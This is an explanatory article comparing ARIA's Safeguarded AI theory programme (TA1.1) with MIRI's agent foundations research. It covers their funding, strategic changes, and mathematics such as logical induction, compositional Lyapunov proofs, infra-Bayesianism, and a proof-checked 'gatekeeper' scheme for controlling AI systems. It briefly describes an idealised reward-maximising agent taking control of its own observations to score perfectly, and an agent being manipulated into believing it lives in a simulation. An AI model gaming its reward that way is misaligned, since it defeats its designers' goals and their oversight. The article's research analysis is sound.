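# ARIA's Safeguarded AI theory programme (TA1.1) and MIRI's agent foundations research compared

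## The two programmes, their funding and where they stand

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and keep doing so as it becomes more capable. Theorists often treat an AI system as an agent, meaning something that receives observations and chooses actions, which then affect what it observes next. Thermostats and chess programs both fit this definition, but alignment researchers worry about agents that can plan across the whole range of human affairs.

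Two research efforts have tried to treat parts of this problem mathematically. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California, began the first in 2013. It later called this work agent foundations, meaning the mathematics of how an ideal or reliable agent reasons, decides and models a world it is part of. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government agency that funds high-risk research, opened the second, a programme called Safeguarded AI, in 2024. Its theory part is Technical Area 1.1 (TA1.1). Mathematicians in TA1.1 design formal languages in which people, and later AI systems, can describe part of the world, state what an AI system must not cause in it, and prove that a given system complies.

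That last step is formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually with a computer check, that a system meets a stated requirement. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody thought to try, a proof covers every case that the description of the system allows. The proof is therefore only as good as the description, which is why ARIA began with the languages.

Most of the TA1.1 teams work in or near category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them and how those maps combine. For example, a map from A to B and a map from B to C combine to give a map from A to C. This appeals to engineers because they build large systems out of parts. Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's restated thesis of May 2026, that electronic circuits, the syntax trees of computer programs and Petri nets (diagrams of how tokens move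 through a process) are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so a single framework might cover them all. The mathematician John Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, guessed at a more practical motive, that software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and yet easier to verify.

### MIRI: from mathematics to public argument

MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and took its present name in January 2013. That year it shifted from conferences and outreach to mathematical research, much of it done at workshops for invited mathematicians. In 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the open problems in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda that MIRI later reissued with "Agent Foundations" in its title.

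In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research that needed software engineers as well as mathematicians. Soares described it only in outline in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, because MIRI had decided to keep new results private unless it saw a reason to publish them. The agent foundations group continued to publish during this time. In December 2020 Malo Bourgon, who then ran MIRI's operations, reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the research begun in 2017 had made limited progress and that the research leaders were looking for more promising approaches. MIRI scaled back the engineering work from then on.

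Agent foundations research continued after the programme that had overshadowed it ended, but not for long. In January 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed before somebody built an AI system smarter than humans, and they concluded that the remaining hope was to persuade governments to halt attempts to build one. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter reported that the agent foundations team was leaving.

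MIRI has since carried out its stated plan. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. The institute began 2026 with two main teams, one working on communications and the other on the technical side of international agreements on AI. People outside MIRI continue the agent foundations research.

### TA1.1: twenty-two teams and one book

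ARIA published its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, on 11 April 2024. The programme's first director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, planned three parts: "scaffolding" (languages and the software to support them), machine learning (AI systems trained to use those languages) and applications in industry. The theory came first because, in ARIA's words, "the bulk of our programme thesis depends on" it making progress.

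In the call, ARIA acknowledged that little was known about how to reach the programme's aim. Applicants did not have to address the whole aim or know all the mathematics listed in the requirements. Each had to name one problem that was plausibly critical to the aim, give success criteria that could in principle be encoded in a proof assistant such as Lean, and compare two or three ways of solving the problem. ARIA thought part of the difficulty was that mathematical modelling was divided into groups that did not know each other's abstractions, and it hoped to fix this by bringing them together. It expected to make between 10 and 16 awards.

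ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes 22 projects of quite different kinds in its announcement of the teams. Mirco Giacobbe in Birmingham works on certificates that bound the probability that a system will misbehave over time. Sam Staton's group in Oxford works on imprecise probability and on version control for models. David Corfield, an independent philosopher, works on conceptual tools for the other teams. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI had previously supported, also received an award.

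ARIA wanted this work to produce a single "dissertation-length definition" of the languages, which the rest of the programme would use as its reference. The original timetable had two phases. Awards in the first would last until September 2025. In March 2025 ARIA would decide on a second phase, with an estimated budget of £1.9m, to run until September 2026. Existing teams would apply again, new teams could compete with them, and one team would act as lead author.

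The open competition for this second phase seems never to have taken place. The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the archived calls for every technical area, and the only one for TA1.1 is from 2024. Work did continue, however. In its current list of teams, ARIA marks 15 of the 22 projects "active" and seven, including Kosoy's, "closed", but doesn't explain either word. The first awards were due to end in September 2025, so a project active in 2026 presumably has money from a later decision.

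In November 2025, when some 60 people from the programme met in Edinburgh, Baez, an outsider, wrote on his Azimuth blog that Dalrymple had changed the plan (*Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, 2025). The original plan was for David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK, an institute for applied category theory, to merge all the teams' formalisms, which would have been a huge job. According to Baez, all but a few teams had now been "cut off from the main project" and could do as they liked. The remaining teams would concentrate on software for programming with categorical concepts, Myers's "double operadic" theory of how systems fit together from smaller parts, and worked examples. Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others would write a 300-page "thesis" by September 2026.

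Baez's account needs some caution, because he had chosen to stay out of the programme and apologised in advance for errors. It also does not fully match ARIA's labels. ARIA lists Jade Master's project as closed, yet Baez says Master is building one of the examples, so "closed" may mean only that a particular award has ended. But his main claim agrees with other evidence. MATS's *Sophie Libkind*, a profile from a mentoring scheme for AI safety researchers, names Libkind and Myers as joint leaders of TA1.1 and identifies the double operadic theory as its basis. The September 2026 deadline is also when the second phase was due to end. The second phase most likely went ahead in substance, but with a core group instead of an open contest and one team's theory instead of a merger of many.

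As for the book, Ammann was still promising a "reference definition of these languages" in May 2026, along with a library of results about how models combine. In a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple said he expected a thesis of hundreds of pages to appear in September. No public copy had turned up by early December 2026. The programme's smaller products include a notebook of posts hosted by the research lab Ink & Switch. One post introduces an extended kind of Petri net and applies it to an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. Another introduces alifib, an experimental language and proof assistant in which programs are diagrams. Dalrymple also described an early-stage database that checks proofs as many users build them together. He conceded that the world-modelling work had not yet produced anything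 people could "go and play with".

### The change of plan in November 2025

TA1.1 narrowed in the same month that ARIA changed the wider programme. ARIA had planned to give £18m to a single non-profit, which would train AI systems to write models and proofs in the new languages. It had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but it cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline.

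Dalrymple gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous twelve months, every leading model had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would "come online soon by default". He told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select nobody. The technology officer asked why they did not stop at once, which Dalrymple had not realised was possible, and the matter was settled in a call to the chief executive.

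The £18m went to the tools area, which covers theory but also software infrastructure, the interfaces through which people check what AI systems produce, and research on how institutions should govern the results. Ammann set out the reasons again in May 2026 and added a political one. The original thesis was written in the hope of an international consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an AI system act only once a proof about its behaviour has passed a check. According to Ammann, such a consensus had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would aim to make society more resilient instead. Dalrymple said more bluntly in the podcast interview that, as a strategy for preventing the release of a dangerous superintelligence, the method "would need to have been ready now".

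By then he had stepped down as director but stayed on as technical adviser. Ammann succeeded him in the spring of 2026. ARIA assured the tools teams on its main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change. But in industrial applications, it dropped a planned second round on physical systems and put £22m into eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure. The tools area was fully funded as of May 2026, and the whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

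### Two ways of paying for mathematics

TA1.1's funding is small relative to the attention it has drawn. ARIA offered up to £3.5m for the first year, out of £59m for the whole programme. If it had spent exactly £3.5m on 22 projects, the average award would have been about £159,000, enough for one or two researchers. With the £1.9m provisionally planned for the second phase, theory's share would have been about 9% of the total. The money has still had a noticeable effect on applied category theory, a small field. In August 2025, Baez noted that many of Britain's applied category theorists were involved and that ARIA largely funded the UK branch of the Topos Institute.

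MIRI was funded by donations and unrestricted grants. Its largest institutional backer was the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in 2016, and said on the grant's page that it had "strong reservations" about the research. Its technical advisers had reviewed several of MIRI's papers and were unimpressed by both the amount of progress and its relevance to the risks from AI.

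In July 2017, Daniel Dewey, who then oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, gave his personal view in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. "Highly reliable agent design" is another name for much of agent foundations. Dewey doubted that the results would apply to the advanced AI systems people would actually build. Few AI researchers outside MIRI had come to advocate the work, which he took as evidence against it. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to learn from people how to reason. In MIRI's favour, he cited its staff's thoughtfulness and good record.

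In a reply that Dewey quoted in the post, Soares said the critics were looking for the wrong kind of use. MIRI expected that a better basic understanding of, say, reasoning about actions one does not take would help people understand the first very capable systems in a general way, and so help with many different failures, including ones nobody had yet thought of. It did not expect to give engineers a finished component. This position is coherent but very hard to test, so a funder who accepts it has no obvious point at which to conclude that the work has failed.

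Open Philanthropy was partly persuaded of the value of MIRI's research. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75m over three years, citing a machine learning researcher's very favourable review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. In 2020 it recommended a further $7.7m over two years. In 2021 MIRI announced its largest gift to date, worth about $15.6m, from an anonymous donor who had invested in cryptocurrency. MIRI was therefore not short of money while it was scaling back its research, which makes its own explanation, that the work was not succeeding fast enough, more credible.

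ARIA could not measure TA1.1's progress towards a goal that nobody had yet defined, and its call states that technical performance metrics would not drive the work. It proposed instead to measure how useful the teams were to their colleagues. Twice a year, every team would answer a confidential survey about whether it and the other teams used each other's results, how its peers rated it as a collaborator, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about its work. The teams would also submit light quarterly reports on progress and costs, and meet every quarter to look for ways to fit their abstractions together.

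ARIA described the answers as an approximation to each team's Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory. A team's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the programme's total value when it joins, averaged over every order in which the teams could join one at a time. That amount depends on which teams are already there. If two teams are worth nothing apart and ten together, each scores five. A team with a theorem that nobody can combine with other work gets credit for the theorem alone. With 22 teams there are more than four million possible groupings, and nobody could put a value on each, so ARIA has to use the survey instead. The survey rewards work that others can take up within a year or so. That makes sense for an agency assembling a common language, but work justified by Soares's kind of argument, in which the benefit is general and comes late, would have done badly.

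The two programmes also differ sharply in their publication rules. Everything from TA1.1 must be published under an open licence, with a pledge not to enforce any patents against other users. MIRI published its agent foundations work too, but from 2018 it kept its newer research private by default, so outsiders had little evidence for judging that research or the decision to abandon it.

ARIA and MIRI could both stop research easily, for different reasons. ARIA gives its programme directors wide discretion. They choose the portfolio after hearing from expert reviewers, and a team that wants to switch to another problem must first discuss it with the director. In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), its chair, Matt Clifford, defends the freedom "to stop projects and redirect funding when things don't work out" as good stewardship of public money, and the report counts the changes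 to Safeguarded AI among its examples of reshaping the portfolio. ARIA's awards also had fixed terms, so it could let one lapse without dismissing anyone, and teams outside the core kept any university posts they had. MIRI's researchers were employees whose work had no set end date. Its leaders could redirect the institute whenever they changed their minds, and when they did so in 2024, the agent foundations team had to find somewhere else to work.

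Both bodies gave the speed of AI progress as a reason for their decisions, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions from it. MIRI's leaders decided that the mathematics could not be finished in time and stopped supporting it. Dalrymple decided that AI systems would soon do much of the proving, which made the languages and tools for checking their proofs a better investment than before.

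## What each programme set out to prove

MIRI and ARIA both started from the view that testing cannot show that a very capable AI system is safe. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment that used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the parts that seemed relevant would not have produced this design. ARIA made a similar argument about language models in its 2024 thesis, saying that users will try prompts that the testers did not, or chain many calls to the model together in new ways.

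MIRI wanted to define mathematically the problem that any intelligent agent faces in the real world. ARIA wanted to prove mathematically that a particular AI system would stay within an agreed limit on harm, in a setting people had described beforehand.

### MIRI's four topics

According to Soares and Fallenstein, designers can be formally confident in a system only if they know exactly what problem it should solve and why that particular system, with all its shortcuts, should solve it. Nobody can explain why a particular smarter-than-human system should work before practical designs exist, but theorists can define the problem in advance, so MIRI worked on that.

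MIRI took computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, could not be a mere machine, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out every move and reply as a branching tree and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but it shows what a practical chess program approximates. Without it, a programmer would struggle to justify trusting the program's rules of thumb. Chess is an easier case than most because its rules already define the legal moves and what counts as winning. Much of MIRI's agenda was an attempt to define the equivalents for an agent acting in the real world.

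*Realistic world-models* was one of four topics that Soares and Fallenstein listed under reliable agent design. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction describes an ideal learner that receives a stream of data and favours the simplest explanations of it. This learner is outside the world that produces the data, whereas a real agent is part of that world. MIRI called the problem of closing this gap naturalized induction. Marcus Hutter later extended Solomonoff's theory to agents that act and receive rewards. But because the reward reaches the agent as an observation, a sufficiently clever agent could get the most reward by taking control of what it observes, so it might score perfectly by Hutter's standard without achieving anything its designers wanted.

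*Decision theory* concerns what makes an action the best one available. A deterministic program will take only one action, so comparing its options means working out what would happen if it took an action that it does not take. Suppose the program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and recommends betrayal, although the copy is certain to make the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that accounts for this logical link. It would also have to cover an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that matches the agent's choices only 98% of the time.

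*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. For example, someone with complete plans of an elaborate machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes may still be unable to work out which chute the ball will come from. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that reasoners know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

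The last topic, *Vingean reflection*, is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and concerns how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself. An AI system that designs its own successor cannot check everything the successor would do, because if it could predict every action, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore needs general grounds for trusting the successor. It cannot simply argue that the successor reasons the same way it does and that this way of reasoning is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system of any real strength cannot prove its own consistency, and systems that try to reason in this way run into contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein thought existing verification methods might show that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but they saw an AI general running an entire war as a different kind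 of problem.

### ARIA's steps from model to proof

ARIA's 2024 thesis begins with a *world-model*, a mathematical description of the possible states of some part of the world and how they change. For an electricity grid, the states might include the demand in each town and the condition of each power line. The AI controller is one component of the model. People have to audit the model carefully, because every later step relies on it.

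In its call for proposals, ARIA asked for a language that could express many existing kinds of model, from differential equations to Petri nets and games with several players. The language also had to combine models of different kinds, for example when a system switches between modes, shares a boundary with another system, or feeds its output into another system's settings. ARIA thought that using a single probabilistic model would often mean assuming more knowledge than anybody has, so it wanted descriptions that define a class of models, and the limit on harm had to hold in every model in the class.

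Next comes the *specification*, a formal statement of what the system must or must not bring about. Some useful properties concern only the AI system's inputs and outputs, such as whether a small change to an image changes the label that a classifier gives it. Physical safety is different because it concerns what happens in the world, which is why the specification needs a world-model. ARIA gave this example, put here partly in words:

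P(the AI controller's operation harms some person who would have escaped that harm had it done nothing) < 1/10,000

Evaluating it means running each scenario through the world-model twice, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing. The scenario fixes everything left to chance, such as the weather and equipment failures, so the two runs differ only in what the controller does.

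Suppose, for example, that there are 100,000 equally likely scenarios, and at most one person comes to harm in each. With the AI controller running, someone comes to harm in 12 of them, but in five of those the same person would have come to harm anyway. That leaves seven in 100,000, below the limit of ten, so the system passes. But if the class also contains a model with harsher winters that gives a figure of 11, the system fails.

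The comparison with doing nothing has odd effects. A controller gets no credit for preventing harm, so one that saved 500 people and injured 11 others in separate scenarios would fail. But if doing nothing would be disastrous, as it might be for a power grid, most of the harm the controller does would not count, because the victims would have suffered anyway. ARIA offered the formula only as an illustration, and planned to have the people affected deliberate about which risks were acceptable.

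A realistic model has infinitely many scenarios, so nobody can go through them one at a time. Instead, the AI system, or another one, must produce evidence, called a *proof certificate*, for a small trusted program, the *checker*, to confirm. Finding a certificate may be very hard even when checking it is easy, just as factoring a large number is much harder than multiplying the factors together. ARIA could therefore leave the search to untrusted AI systems, as long as people could trust the checker.

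Under the gatekeeper workflow, a system whose proof fails the check is not deployed, and the scenarios in which it failed can be used as further training data. The proof does not have to cover everything the AI system might do. The training approach ARIA considered most promising pairs a powerful AI system with a simpler backup controller. Before each action, a program checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

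ARIA's scheme meets both of MIRI's requirements because the specification defines the problem and the certificate shows that the system solves it. But it meets them only for one system at a time, and only relative to a human-written model.

### A theorem from each side

MIRI's work on logical uncertainty led to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which presented logical induction as a partial solution. Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A mathematical truth follows from anything. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a reasoner that obeys these laws must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated any digits.

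Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a theorem prover adds to its list of proved statements, the reasoner sets prices, and traders buy and sell at them. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit the market using a strategy that a computer can generate efficiently (in polynomial time).

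Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any theorem prover that keeps running, some computer program is a logical inductor, provided the program has as much computing time each day as it needs. To construct one, they list all the efficient traders and combine them into a single firm, limiting each trader's losses and giving less money to those further down the list. They then set each day's prices so that the firm can make almost no profit.

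Many properties of good reasoning follow. If a statement's price kept swinging up and down, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If a fast program produces one theorem after another, the inductor comes to give each new one a probability close to 1, often long before the prover reaches it. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor's probability that a distant digit is 7 approaches 10%. The inductor also comes to trust its own later beliefs, within limits that avoid the usual paradoxes.

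An engineer could not do much with this directly. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and they proved that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long the inductor will take to become confident of it. Such a program could be used to decide which statements are provable, which no program can do. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) hoped for a less direct use. The designer of a practical system that reasons about computer programs, or about itself, could compare its shortcuts with an ideal method known to behave well, just as the tree serves as the ideal in computer chess.

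In TA1.1, *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) shows how to combine proofs about the parts of a system into a proof about the whole. A Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number, zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else, like the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl. If the number always falls, the system returns to rest, and an engineer can prove this without solving the equations of motion. If the system receives inputs, the number may rise, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the input, so small disturbances cause only small departures from rest.

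Capucci and Myers assume that an engineer knows the equations for every part and has already found a Lyapunov function for each. The engineer must also state what each part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. They prove that the parts' functions add up to a Lyapunov function for the whole system if the guarantees of connected parts cover one another's assumptions and one further check succeeds.

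An example with invented numbers shows what the check is for. Suppose the second part of a system takes the first part's output as its input. Let V measure how far the first part is from rest, and W how far the second part is. Left alone, V falls at a rate of V and W at a rate of W, but the first part also pushes W up at a rate of V/2. The total, V + W, therefore changes at a rate of −V + V/2 − W, or −V/2 − W, and it falls until both parts are at rest. Capucci and Myers call the allowance for this push "slack". If the push were 2V instead, the total would change at a rate of V − W, which can be positive, so the check would fail. The system would still be stable, and the engineer could show this by weighting the two functions differently, because 3V + W changes at a rate of −V − W. A failed check therefore does not prove that the system is unsafe, but it is a reason to look for a better certificate.

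Control theorists already knew that stable systems connected in sequence remain stable. Capucci and Myers contribute a general method that treats wiring diagrams as mathematical objects. The method has close counterparts for simple automata and for models with chance and hidden information. In principle, an engineer who replaced one pump in a chemical plant could recheck the pump and its connections without redoing every other proof. The engineer would still have to find the Lyapunov functions, and Capucci and Myers leave practical software for future work.

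Their result seems to partly answer a question in ARIA's 2024 thesis about whether safety proofs for a system's components could be combined into a proof for the whole system. They also thank Mirco Giacobbe and David Corfield, who led other TA1.1 projects, for discussions, which are the sort of exchange between teams that ARIA wanted.

The two guarantees differ most in when they apply. A logical inductor becomes reliable eventually, with no general way to tell when, while a Lyapunov function limits the system's behaviour from the start. But logical induction works for any subject that a formal language can express, whereas Capucci and Myers's method requires the equations for every part of the system.

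### Finding concepts in a model, or writing them into it

The two programmes differ most in how they connect a goal to a model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein imagine scoring an AI system by how much diamond exists after it has acted, with diamond defined exactly as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. The world-model might be an arbitrary computer program that predicts observations, with no part labelled "carbon", so someone has to find the atoms in it before the definition can be applied. This is hard if the program simulates atoms, and harder if it simulates quantum physics, where atoms are not among the basic objects. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification (an ontology is the set of kinds of thing a model contains), and they did not offer a solution.

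TA1.1 avoids much of this difficulty by having people and AI systems write the model explicitly. ARIA wanted terms such as "harmed" to be defined in the same language as the world-model, so that whoever writes the model would specify from the start which states count as harm. AI assistants would draw on scientific papers and data to propose changes to the model, which people would review much as programmers review code. ARIA wanted a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people can write lists of the kinds of thing in the world, as they already do with differential equations, rather than one fixed list.

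A drawback of this approach is that somebody must write down everything relevant to safety. The proof also covers only how the AI controller behaves in the written model, so the controller may have learned an internal picture of the world that nobody understands.

A smaller version of MIRI's problem arises when two written models describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Capucci and Myers prove that a safety proof for the simpler model carries over to the detailed one if a map takes every state of the detailed model to a state of the simpler one and agrees with how both models change. A state of the detailed model counts as safe if the map takes it to a safe state. In effect, the map translates the concept "safe" from one ontology to another. But somebody has to supply the map, and MIRI asked how to find one when the detailed model is a program that no person wrote.

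### From power grids to software

The demonstrations that ARIA proposed in 2024 mostly involved physical systems and operations, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and running clinical trials. After the change of plan, ARIA's 2026 thesis added operating systems, cryptographic software, compilers and computer chips, and made cybersecurity the first priority. It cited a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Formal verification had taken too much human work to be practical for large systems, and ARIA expected AI to make it practical.

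This makes the modelling easier, since a computer program follows exact rules, while equations for a power grid are only an approximation. It also changes what many of the proofs are about. In 2024 ARIA mainly wanted proofs about AI systems that control something. It still wants those, but many of its new targets are code or chip designs that an AI system has produced, and a proof that the code is correct is not a proof about the AI system that wrote it. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein called program verification crucial for building extremely reliable programs, but they left it out of MIRI's agenda mainly because many other researchers were already working on it.

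## An account of uncertainty that reached TA1.1 from agent foundations

ARIA wanted limits on harm that hold in every model in a class, so it needed a way to represent uncertainty that a single probability can't express. One of the definitions it cited came from research on naturalized induction, MIRI's open problem of how an agent should learn about the world that contains it.

### A predictor outside its world

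Solomonoff's ideal predictor treats every computer program that might be producing its data as a possible explanation, and its guarantees depend on one of those programs being the true source. No computer can run the predictor itself, so none of those programs describes a world that contains it. A practical agent is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about and is computed by it. It has a similar difficulty because it is too small to hold a full description of that world.

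*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) describes a further problem. Physicists state their laws in terms of particles and fields, but an agent with a camera receives pixels. To predict the pixels, the agent needs the laws of physics plus "bridge rules", which specify where the agent is in the universe and how to translate the state of the universe into pixels. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules probably take longer to write down than the laws. An agent that looks for the shortest complete hypothesis may therefore miss the simple physics that a scientist would look for.

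If someone throws a towel over the camera, "all my pixels are black" is a simple event in the agent's own terms, so a hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever this happens needs little added complexity. A physicist would dismiss the idea, because an event at one particular camera is very complicated to describe in terms of particles. The agent also cannot use evolution or its own manufacture to explain why it exists, because its hypotheses cover only what it observes. Kosoy and Appel also worried that the agent could be manipulated. A simulated world could have much simpler bridge rules than the real one, so the agent might become convinced that it lived in a simulation and do what the imagined designers wanted.

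One reply is that an ideal predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes before it learns the bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel answered that practical learners may need far more time to learn a longer hypothesis. For example, an agent that has to guess a password of n binary digits needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra digit doubles the time. They also pointed out that a rare mistake can be very harmful.

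Kosoy's tie to MIRI was fairly loose. In the April 2022 podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan introduced her as a MIRI research associate. Kosoy later named MIRI as one of five recent funders in an undated grant application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. MIRI's grant went to her personally, not to her research group.

### Sets of probabilities in place of one

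*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* builds on infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's theory of learning and decision. They designed the theory for worlds that none of an agent's hypotheses fully describes. It uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, an idea from earlier work by economists and decision theorists on Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can express as a single probability. An infra-Bayesian agent finds the worst result each plan could have under any distribution in the set, and chooses the plan whose worst result is best.

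Kosoy gave Filan an example of how averaging over everything one doesn't know can go wrong. A learner sees a sequence of ones and zeros and understands only the even-numbered places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the even places hold a one 90% of the time and the odd places a third of the time. The learner considers two hypotheses. Hypothesis A gives 90% for the even places and, as a default, 50% for the odd ones. Hypothesis B gives 80% and 30%. A is exactly right about the even places, but B fits the whole sequence better, so a Bayesian learner becomes almost certain of B and ends up wrong about the even places, which it could have understood. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give 90% for the even places and place no constraint on the odd ones, so nothing in the odd places counts against it.

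*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* uses a kind of set called a *homogeneous ultracontribution*. Its members are "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that the total may fall short of 1. A contribution θ gives each possible outcome x a number θ(x), with

θ(x) ≥ 0 for every x, and Σ θ(x) ≤ 1

A homogeneous ultracontribution Θ is a non-empty set of contributions that is closed, convex and downward closed. "Closed" means that it includes its own boundary, "convex" that it includes every mixture of its members, and "downward closed" that reducing any of a member's numbers gives another member. If f(x) is the loss from outcome x, and no loss is negative, the set's verdict is the largest expected loss that any member gives:

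Θ(f) = max Σ θ(x) f(x), taken over every θ in Θ

The numbers in one contribution represent chance, while a choice between several contributions represents Knightian uncertainty. If the numbers in a contribution add up to less than 1, it can represent a process that may produce no outcome, such as a program that sometimes runs forever.

Suppose engineers have two models of a pump, one giving a 1% probability of failure and the other 3%, and no grounds for preferring either. The set contains both models and every mixture of them, including an equal mixture that gives 2%. A guarantee must hold even at 3%. No mixture can be worse than the worse of the two models, so the engineers have to check only those two. If they instead gave the models equal odds, they would calculate 2% and approve the pump under a limit of 2.5%, which the pump would exceed if the second model were correct.

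The two methods can also lead to different choices. If a rival pump fails 2.2% of the time in both models, engineers who use the average will choose the first pump, which fails 2% of the time on average, while engineers who use the worst case will choose the rival. If the bad model is very unlikely, the worst-case method makes the engineers give up a better pump to guard against something that almost certainly won't happen.

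Suppose the pump's control program in the second model also freezes in 5% of runs. The probabilities of failure and normal operation are then 3% and 92%, which add up to 95%. The bound on failure stays at 3%, because the missing 5% adds nothing to the expected loss. If a frozen controller is dangerous, the engineers must list freezing as an outcome and count it as a failure, which raises the bound to 8%.

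### How the agent finds itself

With these sets, the agent can also look for itself in a universe described from the outside. Kosoy and Appel start with a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. They then use a mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* to determine which of those programs the physical world is running. Roughly, the world is running a program if a different output from that program would have required different physical facts.

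Suppose, for example, that the agent does not know whether a program outputs 0 or 1, and believes that a lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. The lamp's state then determines the output, so the world is running the program. If the lamp would be on either way, its state does not show that the program is running. The test works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. Kosoy explained in the discussion under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that, with an ordinary probability distribution, the transform implies that more or less every program is always running.

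The agent knows its own source code, so it can ask where the universe runs that code and with what inputs. It should expect to observe those inputs. This replaces the bridge rules, because the agent can consider the laws of physics as a hypothesis without adding a separate description of its camera.

Kosoy and Appel also define the agent's goals in terms of what the universe computes. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that its designers used to define diamond. This is an answer to Soares and Fallenstein's question about how to find diamonds in an unfamiliar model. Kosoy and Appel work through a small version in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

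However, the theory restricts what an agent can want. The agent can never consider an outcome worse because more computations run in it, a condition Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. It must therefore treat the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome, and can never consider it bad to add a separate world, whatever happens there. A reader objected that people can easily imagine fates worse than destruction, and asked how the theory could describe human values. Kosoy replied that she didn't know, and listed some possibilities. In a review about a year later, she still called this the strongest objection, and said that every solution she knew of meant accepting something philosophically strange. She had made little progress on the theory's open problems but had found no new faults, and it remained her best guess about naturalized induction. Kosoy and Appel had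 not yet proved that their agent learns faster than one that needs bridge rules.

### What TA1.1 could use

ARIA's 2024 thesis cited *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* twice, both times for its use of sets to represent uncertainty. ARIA wanted a single framework for ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty, because even a uniform distribution requires first deciding what counts as an equal share, and for some spaces of possibilities there is no natural way to decide.

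The fifth draft research question in the thesis is about "epistemic conservatism", or caution about what one claims to know. The thesis credits the computer scientists Matteo Mio, Ralph Sarkis and Valeria Vignudelli with a structure that combines chance, Knightian choice and programs that may not finish. According to ARIA, Kosoy and Appel independently discovered "much the same structure", motivated only by AI safety. ARIA asked TA1.1 to unify the two definitions and use the result in its work on systems that mix continuous change, sudden jumps and chance.

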